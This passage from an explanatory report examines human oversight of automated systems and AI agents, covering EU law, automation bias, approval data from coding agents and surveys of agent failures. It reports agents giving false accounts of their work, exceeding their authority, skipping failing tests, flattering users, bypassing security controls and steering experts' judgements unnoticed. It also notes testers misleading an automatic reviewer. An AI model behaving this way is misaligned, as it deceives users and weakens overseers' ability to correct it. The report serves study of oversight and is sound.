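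They distinguish accountability, which means answering for what has happened, from responsibility, which means taking care that things go well. In their view, both are judgements that people make about one another, and no one in the network can bear either alone. They propose seven guidelines, including keeping the design open to revision, checking the software's models continuously and making sure that people can still decide without the device. For example, therapists should be able to assess Noah's progress without the sensor data.

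Kropp and Renner acknowledge that therapists, technicians and families may each assume that someone else will take responsibility, and they don't claim to have a definitive way of organising the work. Their guidelines don't assign it to anyone. Even if everyone agrees that the wristband's software needs continuous checking, one of them still has to do it on any given day.

That is close to what happened in Zurich. The supervisor thought it was the system manager's job to explain the effects of the technical work, but neither of the two system managers made sure that the controller understood them. An expert was in the room to support the controller, but the controller took him for another technician. Responsibility was spread among several people, and nobody told the controller that his conflict warning was off.

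Kropp and Renner also argue that people always authorise the introduction of an AI system, never the system itself. A court or a hospital can therefore start by requiring whoever approved the wristband to say in advance who checks its readings, who can switch it off and who answers for a mistake. Their case is a constructed example based on two research projects, so it can't show whether this arrangement would work better than the usual one.

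### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone should get a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

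- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

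These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under amendments that the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

Article 14 mostly follows the rule that a person can override the machine. The EU regulates aircraft separately, but if the article had applied to them, it would have ruled out much of what went wrong with MCAS. It suits TCAS less well, because the danger there comes from pilots being free to override the system. The words "appropriate and proportionate" leave some room for such exceptions, but the article contains no guidance on how to recognise one.

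It also gives people the power to override but doesn't specify when they should use it. A recruiter who can reject the software's ranking still needs time to read the applications, and a manager who won't complain if she disagrees with it. Without those, naming her as the overseer could create the kind of scapegoat Elish describes.

The article does settle disagreements for one use, identifying people remotely from their face or another physical feature. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately checked and confirmed it, so it can't act if either is unconvinced. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border work where it would be disproportionate.

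## Can people supervise automation that usually works?

The EU's AI Act expects the people who oversee an AI system to notice when it behaves abnormally. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are bad at this when a machine rarely goes wrong. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, and argued that automating the easy parts of an operator's job can make the difficult parts harder.

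### The ironies of automation

The argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. In a typical plant, the operators are left to watch the machine and deal with abnormal conditions.

Operators lose skill without practice, yet they have to take over from automation when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after a long time watching automation, the same operator may overshoot and have to keep correcting, as a beginner does. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people most easily remember what they use often. Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would not get the chance to learn by running plants manually, as the first supervisors of automated plants had.

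Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. In plants run by hand, they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this.

People can't watch an automated system closely all the time. Bainbridge cites research on vigilance from around 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

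A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Even a tireless operator can't follow them in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge considered the operator's task impossible.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. That training matters most where someone has to take over. If stopping a process is simple and cheap, she would have it shut down automatically. Ines, who supervises the invoice agent at Dana's company, is therefore in a better position than a pilot, who has to keep the aircraft flying. If the agent starts behaving strangely, the company can stop all payments for a day and lose little.

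### Do skills really fade?

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying the amount of automation. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, although they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental work that computers normally did, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge's concern about knowledge therefore seems better founded than her concern about manual skill, at least for pilots who had once flown a lot by hand.

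Doctors may lose skills faster. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Each period lasted only about three months. The two groups were different patients, so part of the drop may come from who got an examination without AI, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

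Many pilots worry about losing their skills. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) surveyed 273 pilots of highly automated aircraft at one large airline. Of the 105 who commented on automation in general, a third mentioned fading flying skills. In the whole group, 85.3% reported flying by hand as much as weather and tiredness allowed, though pilots who are proud of their hand-flying may exaggerate how much they do. Some had invented ways to stay alert, such as saying every mode change aloud or treating the autopilot "like a bad copilot". Many had developed these habits outside their formal training, so an airline can't count on new pilots having them.

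### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less well because it usually works. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated it in 1993 with 24 people in a simple flight simulation. Participants steered, managed the fuel and monitored an automatic system that was supposed to detect and fix engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. They caught about 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82% when it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

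In a second experiment, participants watched only the engine system, and they caught nearly all its failures. This suggests that complacency depends partly on where people direct their attention. Someone with three tasks will neglect the one that seems to be working without help. That can be sensible, but it lowers *d*, the chance that a check catches an error, so each check is less useful.

Automation bias, which the AI Act warns overseers about, means following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) asked 80 students to fly a simulated mission. All of them had gauges that the experimenters said were always right, and half also had a computer that announced events and recommended actions. When the computer failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students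 who had only the gauges. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

Professionals can make the same mistake. In a simulator study that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, every pilot who got a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they wouldn't shut down an engine based on such a warning. Researchers relying on a questionnaire would therefore have missed the problem.

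### Does more automation make failures worse?

These experiments mostly compared people with and without automation, or more and less reliable automation. Designers also need to know whether adding more automation makes people worse at handling its failures. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on this question. They ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment from least to most automated, then scored how performance changed with rank, from −1 if it fell consistently to +1 if it rose consistently.

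While the automation worked, more automation went with better performance (an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments). When it failed completely and people had to do the task manually, more automation went with worse performance (−0.34 across nine experiments). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. People also tended to be less aware of the situation when more of the task was automated.

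The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared machines that only supplied information with machines that also chose what to do. The averages were +0.68 and −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action keeps people aware of what is going on, so they cope better if they later have to work without the machine. Only two of the six experiments tested people after a complete breakdown, so the −0.90 is a good reason to worry about agents that choose actions, but not a reliable estimate of how much harm they do.

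Jamieson and Skraaning had objected that most of these experiments used students. Their paper *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a test with licensed nuclear operators. The operators worked through realistic procedures in a full control-room simulator, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures or change their workload, and it improved their awareness of the situation.

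Some of the researchers who did the 2014 analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, disputed this in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They pointed out that the software in the simulator never failed. The operators had to deal with a valve that wouldn't close, and working software should help with that. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the software itself stops working or recommends a wrong step.

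The measure of awareness was also unusual. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues added that the study had only eight crews in each condition and didn't measure routine performance. Operators also reported more problems with being out of touch when they had more automation, which fits the lumberjack effect.

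The objection about the valve is convincing. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment shows that automation need not make experts worse at handling faults in the plant, but it doesn't show how they cope when the automation itself fails. Wickens and colleagues accept that this question remains open for complex workplaces.

### Are people and AI better together?

Supervision can also lower performance when nothing breaks down. In many jobs, a person sees each of the AI's answers and decides whether to accept it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combined systems. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

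In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. People alone got 55% of the reviews right and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. For the birds, people got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the machine. Across all the experiments they analysed, people working with an AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (an effect size of 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (an effect size of 0.54).

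If that is right, giving a person the final say will reduce accuracy in more and more tasks as AI improves. The same researchers examined newer systems in a second analysis, limited to generative AI and drawing on 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People again did better with AI than without it, this time by 0.53. In the smaller set of results that also measured AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone. The uncertainty ranges of the two analyses overlap, so they don't show that the loss has grown.

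AI agents found the papers and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments must have used models well behind the best of late 2026. The overall pattern is still similar to that in the 2024 analysis, although the two share almost no studies.

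In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This favours the design in which Ines enters all changes of bank details and the agent handles routine invoices, over one in which she approves everything it does. The researchers caution that the experiments with divided work may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

A company may have good reason to keep the reviewer even when the AI scores higher. Average accuracy gives every error the same weight, but a reviewer who wrongly rejects a few good invoices may still be worth having if she stops one €8,000 payment to a fraudster. The experiments also compared the human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone, which a company may not know in advance.

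### When there is no right answer

A supervisor can check for wrong answers, but experts also make many decisions on which they could reasonably disagree. People usually assume that an expert working with an agent still makes these decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 professional data analysts. The analysts used Anthropic's coding agent to estimate how much an advice programme had helped a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

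Each analyst had to make four choices between defensible options, such as how to measure productivity. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, the agent's hidden instructions required it to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

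The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would have produced 50%. The four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent also had a randomly chosen preference about the recommendation itself, but this had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The agent therefore seems to have influenced the conclusion mostly through the choice of methods, which a manager who reviewed only the recommendation would not see.

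More than half the analysts considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They may have been persuaded, or they may have accepted the recommendation to save effort; the trial doesn't show which.

No individual analyst made a mistake by following the agent, because both options were defensible each time. Analyses done with AI also had serious flaws less often, at 6% compared with 55% for those done without it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The danger is that many teams use the same model and treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

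The study tested only one task, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. Still, an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and random assignment rules out the explanation that the analysts simply shared the agent's preferences.

### Does supervising agents wear people out?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in the long term, because using agents weakens the attention, judgement and skill that people need to supervise them.

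An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and its user has to review them while doing their own work. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of users who stop paying attention to the requests they approve. They also cite a study of experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies they cite found that people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy.

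Data from real conversations show a similar pattern. *Anthropic Study Reveals Users Skip Critical Checks on AI-Generated Code* (Dicki, 2026) reports on 9,830 conversations with Anthropic's Claude. When Claude produced something like a document or a program, users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question its reasoning. The difference is small, and some users may have tested the program outside the conversation.

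The evidence for lasting harm is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. They describe this as initial evidence, and it may only show that people put less effort into an essay when software helps them. Much of the other evidence also concerns people using AI for their own work, so it doesn't isolate the effect of supervising an agent, which is what the slogan is about.

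Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careless approval more likely. Each step is plausible, but they present the loop as a risk and have not measured it.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The reply is that someone using a search engine only evaluates results, while someone supervising an agent has to authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. This explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

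### Which remedies work?

Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen remedies. Some apply during the work, such as having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, or planting known errors to test whether reviewers notice them. Others, such as regular work without AI, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, are meant to protect skill and attention over time. They also want companies to choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the output. Their paper doesn't test these remedies, but other researchers have tested some of them.

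Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, including having them decide first. In their experiment with 199 people, participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the AI presented its recommendation with an explanation. They still followed some wrong advice, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most. A company that lets its staff choose their software may therefore end up with the least effective safeguards.

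Deciding first may also offer little protection if the agent can argue back. In the Anthropic trial, analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed than if it agreed. They hadn't formally recorded their view. Doing so might have made them hold to it more firmly, and even if they still switched, the record would have shown how often the agent changed their minds. IT之家 reports that the researchers suggest asking for the user's opinion first or having the agent present the best case for both sides.

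Planted errors address a different weakness, which is that people overlook things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search for tools in artificial images resembling X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones afterwards. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into their screeners' X-rays.

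Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company that plants errors can reduce this risk by telling reviewers about each one immediately afterwards. It can also use the planted errors to measure how well reviewers check. If Ines caught 14 of 20, the best estimate of her catch rate would be 70%, although the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%.

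Bainbridge suggested that operators practice by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested a similar idea in 1996, using the engine-monitoring task. Participants who did the task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment were better at catching the automation's failures afterwards. This is good evidence that practice restores attention, but it doesn't show how much practice a doctor or an accountant needs to keep a skill for ten years.

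### From single actions to limits and samples

People can also avoid some of these problems by not judging every action. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that effective oversight "doesn't require approving every action" but does require being able to intervene when it matters. A supervisor can set limits on what the agent may do, then check a sample of its work. Mitchell and colleagues' own remedies include setting limits and reviewing work in batches, so they disagree with this approach less than their title suggests.

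Sampling makes vigilance easier, because Ines can give 20 invoices her full attention in under an hour but could never do that for 1,600. It also lets her estimate how often the agent goes wrong. If she checks 300 randomly chosen invoices perfectly and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If she catches only 70% of errors, the same result lets her be equally confident only that the rate is below about 1.4%. Sampling therefore works well alongside planted errors, which show how many errors she misses and so how far to trust the estimate.

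But reviewing a sample of payments won't catch a bad one outside it. That is acceptable for mistakes that are easy to correct, but not for a large transfer to a fraudster. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that act at superhuman speed, and that some actions may be impossible to undo. Limits have to take effect before such actions, which is why the invoice agent can't change bank details.

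Someone also has to set the limits and recognise a bad invoice in the sample. Ines can do both because she spent years processing invoices by hand. Her successor may have to learn what a bad invoice looks like from the few that the agent gets wrong.

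## How much control do people give AI agents in practice?

Programmers were the first to use AI agents in large numbers, and their agents can run almost any command on a computer. Most of the evidence about how people limit agents therefore comes from coding. Code is unusually easy to test, so the findings may not carry over to law or accounting.

### The controls on a coding agent

Suppose Tomás, a programmer at Dana's company, asks an agent to fix a bug on the page where staff claim travel expenses. The agent reads files, edits some of them and runs commands to test its changes. Products like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex give him several ways to control the agent.

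| Control | How it works | What it asks of Tomás |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for each action | The agent stops before a command or an edit and waits for his answer | Reading and understanding every request |
| Standing permission | He allows a kind of action in advance | Foreseeing everything the rule will let through |
| Automatic approval | The agent carries on without asking him, with or without a second model checking its actions | Accepting that he will learn of some mistakes afterwards |
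| Interruption | He stops the agent in the middle of its work | Watching, and reacting in time |
| Isolated workspace | The computer keeps the agent inside certain folders and may block its internet access | Setting up the workspace and opening it for each new need |
| Undo | He restores an earlier version of the files | Noticing the damage |

Approving each action takes the most attention. One programmer interviewed by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that clicking "every 10 seconds" cancelled out the time the agent saved. Approval requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

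A standing permission can let an agent repeat the same mistake many times. If Tomás allows every command that begins with "python", the agent can run any Python program, including one that deletes his files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands by June, and that rules this broad were common.

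An isolated workspace reduces the number of approval requests without giving the agent more freedom. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the agent has no network access by default and can usually work only within the current project. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that requests fell by 84% when actions inside such a workspace could run without approval. The drawback, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is that someone has to configure each new capability.

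A second model can review actions an agent wants to take outside the workspace. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the workspace and 720 went to the reviewing model, which refused seven. The agents found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, people would have had to review all 720 requests. The researchers caution that testers have misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that actions inside the workspace are never sent to it.

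In August 2026 Anthropic made this kind of automatic review the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, so many new users no longer start by approving each action. Most of the usage data below predate this change.

### What the usage logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's habits differed with experience of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work the agent does after one message from the user.)

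These users signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study came out in February must have averaged about five a day. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how very heavy users differ from occasional ones, rather than how people change as they gain experience.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about five actions per message when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. A model inferred all this from the transcripts, so the percentages are rough. The difference in actions per message suggests that people who know a task well can hand over more of it at once, probably because they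 give better instructions.

Both studies come from the company that sells the product. *SWE-chat*, by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), is an independent source that collects almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. These developers interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns, close to the figure for Anthropic's newer users. After about 46% of their messages, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Counting only interruptions would therefore miss about nine in ten of their objections.

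The two sources differ on how often the agent asks for guidance. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but in SWE-chat it asked in only about 3% of turns. This may be because developers who publish their logs give clearer instructions, or because the studies counted questions differently.

### Careless or watchful?

Automatic approval may rise because experienced users have become careless, or because they have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. Anthropic favours the second explanation because users also interrupt agents more often as automatic approval rises.

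That evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they have less reason to interrupt. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals that would have come earlier. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. And the averages don't show that the people who approve automatically are the same people who interrupt. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while success on the hardest tasks doubled, so people may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

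Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them, and OpenAI's reviewing model approves about 99%. The high approval rate is therefore weak evidence that users are careless, though it is often cited as such. A more informative figure is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they pay more attention when deciding the direction of the work.

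Anthropic tested how carefully people read requests by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the earlier checking model, this means *d* fell by more than two thirds, so each check was worth less than a third as much.

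Anthropic used this result to justify changing its own default. The testers were also working on an invented project, so they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted, and people may be more careful with their own work. That does less to explain the decline during a session, since the project was invented from the start. The decline shows that people tire over an afternoon, but it is little evidence of what happens over months of experience.

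People's own accounts also suggest that they become less careful over months. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful with requests over time. Another 2026 survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, asked 203 developers about the code an agent writes and the actions it takes. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

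Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave agents more freedom approved more actions without close review and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were also more likely to approve actions without a close look (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions this way.

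How carefully people seem to read requests therefore depends on the kind of evidence. In Salerno's survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully. In Anthropic's test, people caught about one dangerous command in seven. In the logs, users clicked "approve" 97% of the time, but the logs don't show whether they had read what they were approving. The three groups were made up of different people, so the gap between the first two figures doesn't measure how much anyone exaggerates, but it is still a good reason not to rely on self-reports here.

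Both readings seem partly right, because they concern different dangers. In Wu's survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky command. People appear to have stopped reading requests closely while continuing to steer the work. This protects them from slow mistakes. Tomás has several minutes to notice if the agent starts redesigning the whole expenses page, but if it runs a command that deletes the database, the data may be gone before he finishes reading it.

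SWE-chat fits this account. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months, while people kept interrupting at about the same rate. Yet code from such sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code people wrote themselves. The agents may have worked on different kinds of projects, but the interruptions didn't catch every flaw.

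### Wanting to be asked, and saying yes

The 20 computer science students who objected when an agent sent an e-mail without showing it to them gave it four other tasks. It found a tuition deadline in a folder, compared three internship offers, planned two days of work and checked which version of an assignment to submit. The students were fairly willing to leave these tasks to the agent, and felt much less need for it to ask first than with the e-mail.

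The students felt the least need for the agent to ask them about the assignment, although submitting the wrong version would have been the most serious mistake. Pochampally and colleagues point out that the agent only named a file, which the student could check before submitting it. The students delegated finding and comparing files but kept control of the submission.

Among the smaller concerns, eight participants were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file without telling them, and several were uneasy that it had opened unrelated financial documents. When asked what would help, 15 wanted better previews and 13 wanted stronger confirmation requests. The study used a single agent and invented documents. All participants did the tasks in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of the e-mail task from the effect of its place in the session.

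Programmers say they have similar boundaries. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% were more willing to grant an agent read-only access, 61.7% said they would never let it see sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrator rights. But 21% of the developers in Wu's survey often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without checking the requests closely.

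An experiment with people from outside the software industry shows why being asked to approve an agent's actions may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond anything the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, a second had a model review them, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

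They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. This group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for people who approved each action and 54% for the model. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but the three designs differed in too many ways to be sure.

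Even 60% is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions instead of commands and had only 18 decisions to make. More than a third of the actions were also unrequested, and people are better at spotting problems that come up often. So 13.6% is probably not a fixed limit on how well people can check an agent. People are more likely to consider a request carefully if it describes the consequences and such requests are rare.

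### When delegation goes wrong

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities and looked for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. They excluded cases where the agent was simply unable to do the task, such as failing to solve a coding problem. They read posts to draft a list of failure types, then used a language model to find more types and sort the posts. They found 6,623 cases of 23 types, in seven groups.

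| What went wrong | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ran on, wasted resources or stopped too early | 29.0% | The agent got stuck in a loop and printed 64 apologies |
| Departed from instructions or the plan | 26.8% | The user approved a plan and the agent did something else |
| Gave a false account | 17.3% | The agent reported updating a file that it had not changed |
| Misjudged its authority | 15.7% | The agent rewrote a text it was only meant to advise on |
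| Was overconfident or flattering | 6.8% | The agent agreed with all feedback |
| Exposed information | 2.5% | The agent revealed customers' names |
| Met the target but missed the point | 1.9% | Asked to make failing tests pass, the agent skipped them |

The percentages reflect what people post about, so they don't measure how often each failure happens. People can't complain about failures they don't notice, so hidden failures are probably more common than the table suggests. People also remember failures poorly. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users to recall a failure, their answers covered only 14 of the 23 types, but after reading short scenarios, at least some participants recognised each type from their own experience.

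The same users tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types). They rated bypassing a security control as one of the most serious, and only five of the 17 people who considered it said it had happened to them. By contrast, 15 of 17 had seen an agent give in to them against the evidence, which users can see in its replies. People may judge some failures more serious because they doubt they would notice them, which could explain part of the correlation. Even so, users can't judge an agent's safety from the annoyances they see every day.

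Users have to do much of the repair work themselves. One participant described comparing all the agent's changes with the original, discarding them and making the fix by hand. They then wrote stricter instructions and stopped relying on the agent's summaries. Changing the instructions was the most common long-term response overall. People tended to change an agent's permissions after it overstepped its authority, and to check its work by hand after it gave a false account of what it had done.

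Supervision can be tiring even when the agent saves time. In Wu's survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents reported a reduced workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. They most often found it demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, and 69% agreed that checking line by line could not keep up with what agents produce.

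### How organisations set limits

A company can take some of these choices away from individuals. OpenAI (2026) lists what security teams need to decide, including which systems an agent can reach, when a person must approve an action and what records explain its behaviour. Administrators of Claude Code can fix one approval setting for everyone. According to Anthropic, Garner Health turned on automatic review for all 550 employees, and the payroll company Gusto adopted it because tired engineers were switching off permission checks entirely. Anthropic chose to feature both customers in its announcement, so they are not evidence of what companies typically do.

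Wu's survey is broader, although it relies on developers' accounts of their own practices. Of the 203 developers, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, 53% restricted what agents could access and 50% had another person review high-risk changes. Only 20% logged or audited what agents did. Without a log, a company may struggle to find out which command caused any damage.

The technology news site VentureBeat asked organisations whether they let agents change live systems without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in August, 56% of respondents at organisations using autonomous agents allowed this or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

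The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% worked at organisations with no autonomous agents, leaving about 118. With a random sample of that size, the 56% figure would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, so a 19-point drop would be hard to attribute to chance alone unless the July sample was much smaller. But the respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, and July's were a separate group. A larger share of August's respondents had the final say on buying AI (53%, compared with 44% in July). The drop also appeared among these buyers, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share of the sample doesn't explain it.

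The survey suggests that August's respondents were more cautious than July's, but it can't show that companies in general changed their minds within a month, or why they might have. The 56% combines the 32% who already allowed such changes for some low-risk agents with the 24% who were working towards it. The total could therefore fall because companies dropped their plans, even if no agent lost a permission it already had.

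Respondents had reason to be cautious. Among those whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said that at least once in the past year, an agent or another AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw.

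## What changes when many people act through agents?

A company can test an agent, limit what it may do and check a sample of its work. But once most of the staff have agents, the results also depend on what everyone asks for and how the agents affect one another. The company might find that expense claims rise gradually although nobody has changed the rules. Thirty booking agents might each arrange a sensible trip to the same trade fair and together take all the hotel rooms, leaving none for the people who have to set up the stand.

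### Asking a machine to cheat

Many people pass up money they could get by lying because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delegating to a machine weakens this restraint. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported the numbers. They earned the sum of their reported numbers in US cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

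In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. The experimenters varied how people instructed the program.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Chose the number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
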